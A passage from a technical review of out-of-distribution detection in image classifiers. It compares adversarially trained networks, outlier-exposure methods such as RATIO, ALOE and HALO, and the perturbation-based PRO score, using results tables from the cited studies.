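Even with a much larger gap between AUROC_correct and AUROC_wrong, the fall in accuracy alone cannot explain the whole fall in AUROC. The control averaged an AUROC of 88.9 at 75.9% accuracy. The largest gap consistent with those figures is an AUROC_correct of 100 and an AUROC_wrong of 53.9. If both had stayed there while accuracy fell to 56.2%, the overall AUROC would have been 79.8, but it was 74.5. At least one of the two components must therefore have become worse.

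Krumpl and colleagues' split by correctness suggests that both did. In the range below the standard network's accuracy, AUROC_correct and AUROC_wrong both fall as accuracy falls, and the two have a rank correlation of 0.87 across networks and detectors. The drop in AUROC_correct is more informative, because a weaker network presumably gets mainly the easier images right, and these should be easier to tell apart from OOD images.

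This rules out the simplest version of the accuracy explanation, in which the detector works as well as before but faces more misclassified images. Accuracy could still matter, because whatever causes a network to misclassify some images may also make it less confident about the ones it gets right, and the decomposition counts that as a fall in AUROC_correct.

### Detectors that depend less on correctness

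Detectors vary greatly in their sensitivity to misclassified images. The table compares MSP with two detectors that use the network's internal features. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image. GRAM checks whether the correlations between features at several layers look like those in the training data. The last column repeats the illustration above, with accuracy falling from 75.9% to 56.2%.

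| Detector | OOD against correct ID | OOD against misclassified ID | Correct against misclassified ID | Loss from lower accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 | 4.5 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 | 1.0 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 | 0.0 |

The first three columns of AUROC values are averages over all 56 networks, so they don't show how each detector does on robust networks alone. The three detectors are within 1.6 points of one another on correctly classified images, and nearly all of MSP's disadvantage comes from misclassified ones.

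GRAM distinguishes a network's correct answers from its mistakes no better than chance. This is an advantage for OOD detection in the strict sense, because the score responds only to unfamiliarity. An operator who wants a warning before any wrong answer would see it as a defect.

### Networks that lost accuracy in other ways

Some of the other 41 networks are useful comparisons because they are about as inaccurate as the robust ones, but for different reasons. One was trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose photographs an algorithm has repainted in the style of paintings so that texture no longer reveals the class. Another was trained on images with added noise, and a third learned its features without labels in a short training run (MoCo v3, 100 epochs).

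| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | L2 series at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized images | 60.2 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| Added noise | 67.3 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 69.0 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

The last column again shows linear interpolations between neighbouring L2 networks. At 67% to 69% accuracy, adversarially trained networks detect OOD images about as well as the others. At 60%, the network trained on stylized images scores 7 points higher than the estimate for an adversarially trained network. Strong adversarial training may therefore harm OOD detection more than such low accuracy usually does, though this rests on one network.

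The same network also helps test whether robust networks detect out-of-distribution images poorly because they ignore fine texture. Stylized training removes texture as a cue to the class, and it lowered AUROC by 4.3 points from the control's 88.9, much less than the drop in robust networks of similar accuracy. In a milder version of this comparison, a network trained to favour shape scored 88.3 and one trained to favour texture scored 89.0. Loss of texture may contribute to poor detection, but it doesn't look like the main cause. The test isn't decisive, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, which aren't the same as texture.

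High accuracy does not guarantee good OOD detection either. The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, classified 80.9% of images correctly but had an AUROC of 74.3, about the same as the network trained at an L2 size of 5. The recipe blends pairs of training images and softens their labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that this network's largest logits fell in a narrower range than the standard network's and overlapped much more between ID and OOD images. When they used the largest logit to detect iNaturalist photographs, FPR95 was 77.5%, compared with 30.6% for the standard network.

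Adversarial training also compresses the margins between logits, so both it and the modern training recipes may hurt detection by narrowing the range of outputs. That would explain why detection can suffer whether accuracy goes up or down. This remains a conjecture for adversarially trained networks, because Krumpl and colleagues analysed the features of the modern recipes in detail but not those of the adversarially trained networks.

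### Digits and clothing shown to an ImageNet classifier

Krumpl and colleagues found that detection of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, which look very different from the colour photographs the networks were trained on, followed the same general pattern as detection of the other categories. It improved as accuracy rose towards the standard network's level and declined beyond it. But the results varied more between networks and detectors than on the near-OOD photographs, where almost every combination did rather poorly.

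Ledda and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 models were similarly inconsistent on MNIST. The ImageNet study covers many kinds of training, so the instability isn't limited to robust networks. Training changes how a network responds to images unlike any photograph, and the usual training objectives don't control the direction of that change.

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that a network's early layers may contain the information needed to recognise such simple images, and that this information may fade by the last layer, which most detectors use. GRAM, which also uses the earlier layers, was notably stable on these sets. The Mahalanobis detector that remained effective on digits in Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests can also use several layers, which fits this suggestion.

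### The interaction of detector and training

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The OOD category accounted for 34% of it, the choice of network for 10% and the choice of detector for 7%. The interaction between network and detector accounted for another 21%, more than their separate effects combined, so the best detector for one network may be mediocre for another. When the researchers left out the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors perform poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

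Several recent detectors seem to have been unintentionally fitted to standard training. ReAct and SCALE, which clip or rescale unusually large activations, were at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50 and much less reliable on the other networks. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21. GRAM averaged 6.54 but varied less, and it lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average relative to the standard network. MSP ranked fairly low.

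A study that tests one detector on one standard and one robust network therefore can't separate a change in what the network can tell apart from a worse fit between the network and the detector. Averaging over 21 detectors reduces this problem because a few poorly fitting detectors can't dominate the average, but it doesn't remove the problem because many of the 21 were developed on the same kind of standard network. A detector designed for robust networks might recover some of the 14.5 points lost at an L2 perturbation size of 5.

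The models in the series also share a single architecture. Krumpl and colleagues added four vision transformers, a newer type of network, but none was adversarially trained.

### Counting misclassified images as errors

Zhu and colleagues tested eight ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with L2 limits on perturbation size. Their measure treats misclassified images as ones the detector should reject, because labelling a dog as a cat can do as much harm as labelling an airplane as a cat. By the same reasoning, the detector should accept a blurred or noisy image of a dog if the classifier still labels it correctly.

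Their measure is the detection error rate (DER):

DER = (correctly classified images rejected + all other images accepted) / (all test images)

DER99 uses the threshold that 99% of the correctly classified *training* images score above. Suppose a network classifies 750 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the detector rejects 20 of those 750 and accepts 170 of the 250 misclassified images. The DER is (20 + 170)/1,000, or 19%. On a test set that contains only new classes, no prediction can be correct, so the DER is the share of images accepted.

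Zhu and colleagues averaged DER99 over eight test sets. Four contain new classes (textures, iNaturalist and two sets of scenes), and four contain ImageNet's own classes, including corrupted images and drawings. Weak adversarial training made little difference. At an L2 perturbation size of 1, MSP's DER99 was 15.32 points higher (worse) than with the normally trained network. The standard ResNet-50 in their main comparison had a DER99 of 31.59% with MSP, which would put the robust network at about 47%.

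Lower accuracy raises the DER because it gives the detector more mistakes to catch, but it can't explain most of this increase. If the detector kept rejecting the same share of correct and of misclassified images, the DER on a set of known classes could rise by no more than the fall in accuracy, and on a set of new classes it wouldn't rise at all. For the DER to rise by an average of 15.32 points over all eight sets, accuracy would then have to fall by an average of more than 30 points on the four sets of known classes. In Krumpl and colleagues' series, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by only 5.4 points at this perturbation size. The detector itself must have become worse at separating reliable from unreliable predictions, at least at this threshold.

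The threshold probably also explains why the loss looks so much larger than the 2.9-point drop in AUROC in the other study. DER99 depends on the least confident 1% of correctly classified training images. If adversarial training lowers the confidence of even a few of those, the threshold drops and the network accepts many more OOD images. The choice of threshold matters even without adversarial training. With MSP, the standard network accepted an average of 38% of the images in the four new-class sets at the 99% threshold and 20% at the 95% threshold.

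Both studies find that weak adversarial training has little effect on out-of-distribution detection and that strong adversarial training makes it much worse. But they probably tested some of the same networks, since both cite the same 2020 paper as a source of their robust networks, so the two results are not fully independent. Zhu and colleagues' result is better seen as a check that the decline doesn't depend on using AUROC or on penalising the detector for rejecting images the classifier gets wrong.

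The best detector for a robust network depends on the measure. Zhu and colleagues tried nine detectors, not including GRAM, and MSP was almost always the best by DER99 because it also detects the network's mistakes on familiar images. GRAM can't detect such mistakes at all, so it would probably do worse by DER99 on a network that makes many of them, however well it separated new classes from old.

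## Adversarial training that includes outlier images

Robust classifiers may detect out-of-distribution images poorly because ordinary adversarial training uses only in-distribution images, or because of adversarial training itself. Researchers can test these explanations by adding outlier images to the training set and training the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. In most such experiments, the robust network regains much of the detection performance it had lost on unperturbed images, but it often still performs worse than a standard network trained on the same outliers.

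### Confidence far from the training data

This line of work began with a theorem about networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if one multiplies almost any input x by an ever larger factor α, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1. The proof runs as follows:

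1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within a region, each unit is either on throughout or off throughout, so every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. As α grows, αx moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it later. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
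3. In that last region, the logit for class k is α·s_k + b_k, where s_k and b_k are fixed numbers. The lead of the class with the largest s_k over every other class grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose the logits of three classes are 2α, 1.5α and α. The top probability is 0.51 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same linear part in any region, but Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. They also proved that a different kind of classifier, whose outputs fade with distance from the training images, gives almost uniform probabilities far away, so the problem comes from the architecture and can be avoided.

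The theorem doesn't directly cover SVHN or KMNIST, because it concerns inputs scaled up without limit, and pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The strokes of a KMNIST character are already nearly white, so doubling its pixel values would take it outside that range. A network could have low confidence on every valid image that shows no known class and still approach full confidence beyond the range. The theorem also gives no basis for predicting AUROC, because it holds for both standard and robust ReLU networks, and scaling up a familiar image drives confidence to 1 as well.

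Networks can also be overconfident on valid images, though. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a standard CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. But these images are mostly saturated noise, which is far more unusual than a photo of a house number.

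### Losses that include outliers

Outlier Exposure, the simplest method, adds a penalty for confidence on unaltered outliers. For an outlier with output probabilities p_1 to p_K, the usual penalty is

−(1/K) [log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_K]

The penalty is smallest, at log K for K classes, when all the probabilities are equal. With ten classes, the penalty is 2.30 for equal probabilities and 6.22 when one class has probability 0.991 and the others have 0.001 each.

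An attacker can get around this by searching near an outlier for an image on which the network is still confident. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which Hein and colleagues introduced, therefore penalises confidence on the worst perturbation of each outlier. RATIO, from Augustin and colleagues, and ALOE, from Chen and colleagues, perturb the familiar images too. Both minimise

average over familiar images of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y)] + λ · average over outliers of [max over δ of L(x′ + δ, uniform)]

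The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training. In the right-hand term, L(x′ + δ, uniform) is the penalty above for an altered outlier x′ + δ, and λ sets its weight. RATIO limits the L2 size of the perturbations, and ALOE limits their L-infinity size.

| Training | Familiar images | Outlier images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | None |
| Ordinary adversarial | Perturbed | None |
| Outlier Exposure | Unaltered | Unaltered |
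| ACET | Unaltered | Perturbed |
| AOE | Perturbed | Unaltered |
| RATIO and ALOE | Perturbed | Perturbed |

Perturbing only the outliers can make training unstable. When Augustin and colleagues tried ACET on a ResNet-50 with web images as outliers, the network repeatedly ended up with a confidence of about 0.1 on all images, including CIFAR-10 test images. They had to use a smaller network for ACET, but RATIO trained reliably.

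### Noise as the outlier set

The original ACET used artificial noise as outliers. Hein and colleagues shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixel values at random, then blurred the result and restored its contrast. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 per value, almost ten times the usual 8/255, because even a change that large doesn't make noise look like a photograph. The table gives the AUROC of their CIFAR-10 classifiers in percent, using the highest class probability as the score.

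| OOD set | Standard | Unaltered noise added | Perturbed noise added (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Perturbed noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |

Nearly all of the gain on SVHN came from the noise, and perturbing it added only 0.3 points. On photographs of objects and classrooms, neither plain nor perturbed noise helped. Perturbing the outliers also did little harm, and classification error stayed about the same (8.4%, against 8.9% for standard training). Adversarial search during training therefore doesn't always damage clean detection, which suggests that the damage comes from perturbing familiar images.

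For MNIST classifiers, ACET raised AUROC from 97.2% to 99.8% on Fashion-MNIST but reached only 91.2% on EMNIST (handwritten letters), up from 88.3%. KMNIST's characters look more like letters than clothing, so its result would probably be closer to the one on EMNIST.

### Clean detection with and without outliers

The most useful comparison comes from Augustin and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of one architecture with each relevant method. Their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of small web images. For the robust networks below, training limited adversarial changes to an L2 size of 0.5 on familiar images, and RATIO also used a limit of 1.0 on outliers. All values are AUROC in percent on unaltered images, again with the top probability as the score.

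| OOD set | Standard | Ordinary adversarial | Outlier Exposure | RATIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.8 | 93.5 | 99.4 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.6 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| LSUN classrooms | 95.6 | 90.7 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 91.6 | 85.9 | 89.8 | 90.5 |

Ordinary adversarial training lowered detection scores by 3.3 points on SVHN and 6.3 on CIFAR-100. Adding perturbed outliers recovered 3.0 and 5.5 of those points, respectively. With a smaller L2 limit of 0.25 on familiar images, RATIO scored 96.4% on SVHN, compared with 95.3% for ordinary adversarial training, and had the same score as the standard network on CIFAR-100.

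That comparison favours RATIO, because the standard network had no outliers to learn from. Outlier Exposure, which also trains on outliers, scored 2.9 points higher than RATIO on the house numbers in SVHN. Robust training therefore lowered the SVHN score almost as much with outliers as without them. The drop was much smaller with outliers on photographs, shrinking from 6.3 points to 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and from 4.9 to 1.6 on LSUN, and RATIO scored slightly higher than Outlier Exposure on ImageNet photographs. The lack of outliers seems to explain most of the harm on unfamiliar photographs but little of it on SVHN.

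Each of these values comes from one trained network. In another study, AUROC on SVHN had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across repeated standard training runs, so the two drops on SVHN are indistinguishable, and chance could account for part of either. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC on SVHN was 86.8% after standard training and fell to 81.0% after ordinary adversarial training with a limit of 0.25, but was 84.5% with RATIO at the same limit.

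RATIO also helps to test whether lost accuracy causes poor detection. It was only slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary robust network (91.1% against 90.8%). But its AUROC averaged over six OOD sets was 95.6%, higher than even the standard network's 94.2%. Losing accuracy evidently doesn't prevent good detection if the network trains on outliers.

Augustin and colleagues found the same pattern on larger images. They used a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, with the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers. Ordinary adversarial training at an L2 limit of 3.5 lowered average AUROC from 92.7% to 84.3%, while RATIO raised it to 97.2% and Outlier Exposure to 98.9%.

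Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a much smaller L-infinity limit of 1/255. They averaged AUROC over six OOD sets, including SVHN, and also measured it when attacking both familiar and OOD images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 87.2 | 66.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.5 | 25.1 |
| AOE | 97.8 | 78.4 |
| ALOE | 98.3 | 91.3 |

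Here adversarial training lowered clean AUROC by 4.4 points without outliers and by only 0.2 with them. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, it lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points without outliers, but with them ALOE scored 4.0 points lower than Outlier Exposure. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of this difference may be noise. The small perturbation limit is a bigger concern, because Song and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure performed much worse when they combined it with adversarial training at 8/255.

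### Outliers in stronger adversarial training

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, returned to the usual limit of 8/255. Their method starts from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that keeps the ordinary loss on unaltered images and adds a penalty for any change in output under attack. HALO applies the same idea to outliers. Its loss for an outlier x′ is

log K − H(x′) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x′), p(x′ + δ))

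where H is predictive entropy, p(x′) is the vector of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the perturbation moves those probabilities. The network is therefore rewarded directly for high entropy on unaltered outliers, and separately for keeping its output stable. A further "helper" term concerns familiar images that the attack has moved twice the usual distance. It discourages the network from resisting larger changes than it needs to, which would cost accuracy.

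Lyons Keenan and colleagues isolated the effect of the outliers with an ablation, removing parts of the method. TRADES alone had a clean AUROC of 71.9%, averaged over six OOD sets and three training runs. Adding outliers, with the same weight β on stability, raised it to 90.2%. The standard deviations between runs were below one point, and the two networks were about equally accurate under attack (48.0% and 47.1%). This 18-point gain at similar robustness is the clearest evidence so far that much of the harm comes from training only on familiar images. The helper term raised the average AUROC further, to 92.0%.

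In the main comparison, TRADES scored 80.1% on SVHN and HALO scored 94.6%. The difference was larger on MNIST digits, where TRADES scored 51.6%, barely above guessing, and HALO scored 92.3%. Several of Ledda and colleagues' robust models had the same weakness on digits, so training with outliers may remedy it.

Robustness still came with worse detection. A non-robust network trained with Outlier Exposure on the same outliers scored 99.7% on SVHN and averaged 96.6% over the six sets, about 5 points more than HALO. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues lowered β, clean AUROC rose and robustness fell, as one would expect if adversarial training itself does some harm.

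The form of the loss also matters. With the same outliers and limit, ALOE scored 79.8% on SVHN, no better than TRADES without outliers, although its average over the six sets was about 4 points higher. ALOE trains only on perturbed images, whereas HALO keeps a separate term for unaltered ones. At 8/255, the network may not learn enough about clean images from perturbed ones alone. Azizmalayeri and colleagues got a better result from ALOE at the same limit, using photographs of food as outliers. With the top probability as the detection score, its average clean AUROC was 84.3%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

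### Detection under attack as a goal

Most of these methods were designed mainly to protect the detector from attack. The hardest case is an attack on both familiar and OOD images, which can push their scores towards each other. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, however, consider an attack on only one kind of image more reasonable in practice.

Perturbing the outliers during training clearly helps classifiers detect attacked outliers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it changed AUROC on clean images by half a point and raised AUROC under attack from 78.4% (AOE) to 91.3% (ALOE). When Augustin and colleagues attacked SVHN images with an L2 limit of 1.0, AUROC was 0.6% with Outlier Exposure and 81.3% with RATIO.

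A two-dimensional example by Lyons Keenan and colleagues shows why both kinds of image need perturbing. Two familiar classes fill squares near the centre of a plane, and outliers fill two squares towards opposite corners. An attacker can move any point by up to 1.5 along each axis, and the squares are far enough apart for a perfect detector to exist. Four small networks trained on these points:

- With no perturbed points, the network separated unaltered points perfectly, but attacks carried some of them across its boundaries.
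- With only familiar points perturbed, attacks on familiar points failed, but attacked outliers could still pass as familiar.
- With only outliers perturbed, attacks on outliers failed, but attacked familiar points did not stay on the right side.
- With both perturbed, the network classified and detected every reachable point correctly.

The example concerns attacks only. Clean detection was already perfect without any perturbation, so it can't show whether adversarial training harms clean detection.

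ATD, by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, instead trains a separate detector on the features of a robust classifier. A generator produces features meant to fool the detector, which also trains on perturbed familiar images and perturbed outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, ATD's AUROC was 94.3% on clean images and 69.3% when both the familiar and the out-of-distribution images were attacked at 8/255. Without adversarial training of the detector, the figures were 94.7% and 51.1%. Adversarial training of the detector, as opposed to the classifier, therefore lowered AUROC on clean images by only 0.4 points. But ATD doesn't use the entropy of a classifier's output, so this result may not hold for methods that do.

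HALO beat the next best method by an average of 3.15 AUROC points on clean images and 7.07 under attack. The second figure is the mean of its gains with attacks on familiar images (8.99), OOD images (6.79) and both (5.44). The next best method varies by OOD set and attack, and the comparison excludes methods that can't withstand attacks on both kinds of image, including Outlier Exposure. The averages include results on MNIST, where HALO trailed ATD by 7.2 points on clean images and 18.4 when both kinds were attacked.

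Much remains unsolved even with HALO. When both kinds of image were attacked, its AUROC was 61.9% on SVHN and 48.9% on CIFAR-100, the latter slightly worse than guessing. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, no method exceeded 50% under this attack. With Tiny ImageNet as the familiar set, HALO's clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 60.9%, compared with 60.8% for TRADES, so outliers gave almost no benefit there. Li, Chang and Chen published a sharpness-aware defence in August 2025, but its headline result averages clean and attacked images, so it doesn't show how much clean detection improved.

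### Do outliers only teach the look of the test sets?

Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that training on outliers works only when the outliers closely resemble the OOD images the detector will be given, and that they usually don't. For instance, a network might learn to recognise the blur left by shrinking large photographs. It would then do well on test sets made the same way but improve little on others.

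Some of their own results support this. They scored two robust networks with OpenMax, a method that estimates the probability of an unknown class, and gave one of them unaltered photographs of food as outliers. The outliers raised AUROC from 85.0% to 92.2% on LSUN scenes, but lowered it from 80.4% to 58.4% on MNIST digits and from 85.5% to 72.3% on flowers. The average AUROC over eight OOD sets hardly changed.

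The HALO experiments contain another sign of this. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used outliers from TIN597, which shares no images with their Tiny ImageNet test set but appears to be closely related to it. With Outlier Exposure, AUROC was 99.97% on Tiny ImageNet and 90.6% on CIFAR-100, so the detector misranked 3 pairs in 10,000 on the first set and more than 900 in 10,000 on the second. With TRADES, which used no outliers, the two sets were much closer in difficulty, at 77.0% and 71.7%.

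The large gain from blurred noise on SVHN also fits the objection, since many house numbers are blurry and have little fine detail. So do the results for an SVHN classifier that Augustin and colleagues trained with web images as outliers. Outlier Exposure raised its AUROC to 100.0% on four sets of photographs, but only from 97.2% to 97.8% on smoothed noise.

A common reply to this objection is that the outliers and the test images don't overlap. Chen and colleagues, for example, removed every CIFAR image from their copy of 80 Million Tiny Images. This prevents the model from memorising test images, but the outliers may still look like them, so it answers only part of the objection.

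The CIFAR-100 results in Augustin and colleagues' comparison answer this objection better. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the outliers all come from the same web collection, so a detector can't use their general look to identify familiar images. As the objection would predict, Outlier Exposure didn't improve on standard training there (91.4% against 91.6% AUROC). But adding outliers raised the robust network's AUROC from 85.3% to 90.8%, and a shared look can't explain that gain. The network may instead have learned from other pictures of the test classes, because such a large collection probably contains many of them. In that case, the result would still overstate how well the network detects classes that are missing from its outliers.

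The handwritten digits in MNIST look nothing like the object photographs that HALO used as outliers, yet HALO's AUROC on MNIST was about 41 points higher than that of TRADES. But ALOE gained only 19 points from the same outliers. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar set, HALO's results on MNIST also varied so much between training runs that Lyons Keenan and colleagues left MNIST out of that comparison.

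## Scoring a robust classifier by how its confidence falls under perturbation

Adversarial training usually hurts detection when the score comes from the classifier's output on the image alone. It might help if the score also used slightly altered copies of the image, because a robust network learns to stay confident when familiar images are altered, but not when unfamiliar ones are. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO) in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They report large gains on a CIFAR-10 model that they describe as adversarially trained. However, the model's training didn't include a search for worst-case perturbations, so the idea remains largely untested.

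### How PRO computes a score

PRO starts from an existing confidence score g, such as the top probability (MSP) or negative entropy, for which high values suggest a familiar image. It then looks for a lower value nearby:

1. Compute g on the unaltered image and record it.
2. Compute the gradient of g with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step ε in the direction that should lower g.
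4. Compute g on the altered image and record it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has moved K times.
6. Use the lowest recorded value as the score.

With entropy, this means moving the image towards higher entropy and keeping the highest value found.

Here is an invented example with K = 3 and MSP as the score:

| Image | Unaltered | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | PRO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
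| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Plain MSP gives the unfamiliar image the higher confidence score, and PRO corrects the order. The rise at step 3 shows why PRO keeps the lowest value instead of the last. Chen and colleagues found that large steps often raised the confidence of OOD images, even though the steps followed the gradient downwards.

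ODIN also slightly perturbs the image, but to raise the model's confidence. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, it did worse than plain MSP on near-OOD images. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation making the model falsely confident on those images.

PRO uses very small steps. In the example settings Chen and colleagues list for entropy on CIFAR-10, it takes one step of 0.001 on normalised pixels. With a pixel standard deviation of about 0.25, that is 0.06/255 on the original scale, less than a hundredth of the usual adversarial training limit of 8/255.

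### Why a robust network might suit PRO

Chen and colleagues support the idea with a bound. If the average worst-case loss on familiar images is below E, the lowest confidence that a permitted perturbation can produce is, on average, above exp(−E). A loss of 0.5 guarantees an average of at least 0.61, and a loss of 1.0 guarantees 0.37. They derive a similar bound for entropy. With ten classes, the same losses limit average entropy under perturbation to 1.53 and 2.05, though the second limit is weak because entropy cannot exceed 2.30.

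The bound covers only in-distribution images. Chen and colleagues expect confidence to fall further on OOD images because the network was never trained to resist perturbations to them. But robust networks are smoother in general, and Ledda and colleagues found that their robust models also somewhat resisted attacks on OOD images. If adversarial training makes confidence more stable on both kinds of image, the difference PRO relies on could shrink.

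A larger fall in confidence on OOD images doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose a two-class network is 99% confident about a familiar image and 80% confident about an unfamiliar one, and a perturbation narrows the gap between the logits by 1 in both cases. Confidence falls to 97.3% and 59.5%. The unfamiliar image loses about twelve times as much, but only because softmax is flatter near certainty. If the gap narrowed equally for every image, the ranking and AUROC would stay the same, so PRO adds information only if the gap changes by different amounts for different images.

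Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a related point on networks without adversarial training. They applied six mild changes, such as blur and a slight rotation, and measured how far the logits moved. Among images with similar gaps between their top two logits, this movement barely distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones (AUROC 0.515). They tested for errors on in-distribution images and used no gradient steps, so PRO could still do better on OOD images.

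Underconfidence may be another obstacle. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one network so briefly that its average confidence was only 0.255, although it classified 79.3% of images correctly. Its confidence hardly changed under perturbation because its predicted probabilities were already close to uniform. A very underconfident robust network might likewise show little change in confidence for PRO to measure.

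### The training of the "robust" models

Chen and colleagues took their main robust model, LRR, from RobustBench, which ranks it by accuracy under common corruptions such as blur and noise. RobustBench lists the model as pruned to 95% sparsity and trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each training image.

LRR stands for learning rate rewinding, the pruning method that *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) used to make the model. The method trains a network, removes some of its weights, restarts the learning-rate schedule and trains again. Diffenderfer and colleagues wanted small networks that stay accurate on corrupted images. They call this OOD robustness, which is a matter of OOD generalisation, not OOD detection.

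The other three CIFAR-10 models were also trained with data augmentation. Two are ensembles of pruned networks trained with AugMix or Gaussian noise, one with ordinary weights and the other with binary weights. The third is a ResNeXt, another convolutional architecture, trained with AugMix. The same leaderboard includes models adversarially trained at 8/255, but Chen and colleagues report no PRO results for them. Their CIFAR-10 experiments therefore compare a standard model with models trained on augmented data, and include none that were adversarially trained in Mądry and colleagues' sense.

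### Plain and PRO scores on CIFAR-10

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged from the results that Chen and colleagues report for each OOD set. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are MNIST, SVHN, textures and scenes. Each cell shows the result for the plain score first and for its PRO version second.

| Model | MSP, near | Entropy, near | MSP, far | Entropy, far |
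|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.0 → 89.1 | – → 90.0 | 90.7 → 90.5 | – → 91.7 |
| LRR | 90.3 → 90.6 | – → 92.0 | 92.3 → 92.1 | – → 93.4 |
| LRR ensemble | 92.4 → 92.9 | 92.5 → 93.3 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 94.2 → 94.6 |
| Binary ensemble | 90.7 → 90.5 | 91.0 → 91.1 | 93.0 → 92.4 | 93.3 → 93.0 |
| AugMix ResNeXt | 91.5 → 91.3 | 92.1 → 92.2 | 92.6 → 92.7 | 93.2 → 93.2 |

For the first two models, Chen and colleagues show results for plain entropy only in a chart. On the other three, entropy's near-OOD AUROC was 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than MSP's. If the same holds for the first two, PRO improved on plain entropy by roughly 1.5 to 2 points on the standard model and a little less on LRR.

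PRO wasn't consistently more useful on models that were robust to corruptions. With MSP, its near-OOD gain was larger on the standard model (1.1 points) than on any of the robust ones, but with GEN the gain was larger on the robust model LRR (3.0 points) than on the standard model (2.5 points).

PRO changed FPR95 much more than AUROC on the standard model and LRR. With MSP, it lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 48.2% to 35.2% on the standard model and from 39.8% to 27.8% on LRR. Apparently it mainly lowers the scores of OOD images just above the threshold. On the other three models, FPR95 rose by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Plain MSP on the LRR ensemble had an FPR95 of 25.3%, slightly better than the 25.8% of the best PRO score on the single LRR model, though the ensemble also benefits from averaging.

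### PRO against the best score on a standard model

A fair test compares the combination with both the plain score on the same robust network and the best score on a standard network. The first and last rows below take the best result in each column, so each row may include results from different detectors.

| Model and score | Near OOD | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best score | 90.7 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
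| LRR, PRO with MSP | 90.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| LRR, PRO with entropy | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| LRR, PRO with GEN | 93.2 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| LRR, best score without PRO | 91.2 | 92.9 | 97.7 |

With entropy, PRO on LRR beat the standard model's best score by 1.3 points on near-OOD images but did worse than it on SVHN and MNIST. With GEN, it beat the standard model's best score on all three.

LRR also has a different architecture, so these gains don't all come from robustness. Its plain MSP was already 2.3 points better than the standard model's on near-OOD images. The LRR results come from one trained network, while those for the standard model are averages over three.

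The jump on SVHN from 89.9 with plain GEN to 96.9 with PRO and GEN may come partly from different GEN settings, because the search for PRO's step size and number of steps also tuned GEN's own two settings. MSP and entropy have no such settings, so their results better isolate the effect of the perturbation.

### House numbers improve and digits get worse

PRO's gain extends beyond near-OOD images. Adding PRO to MSP, entropy or GEN raised AUROC on SVHN and lowered it on MNIST in all thirteen comparisons across the five CIFAR-10 models. For example, with MSP on LRR, AUROC went from 90.9 to 92.4 on SVHN and from 94.1 to 92.0 on MNIST.

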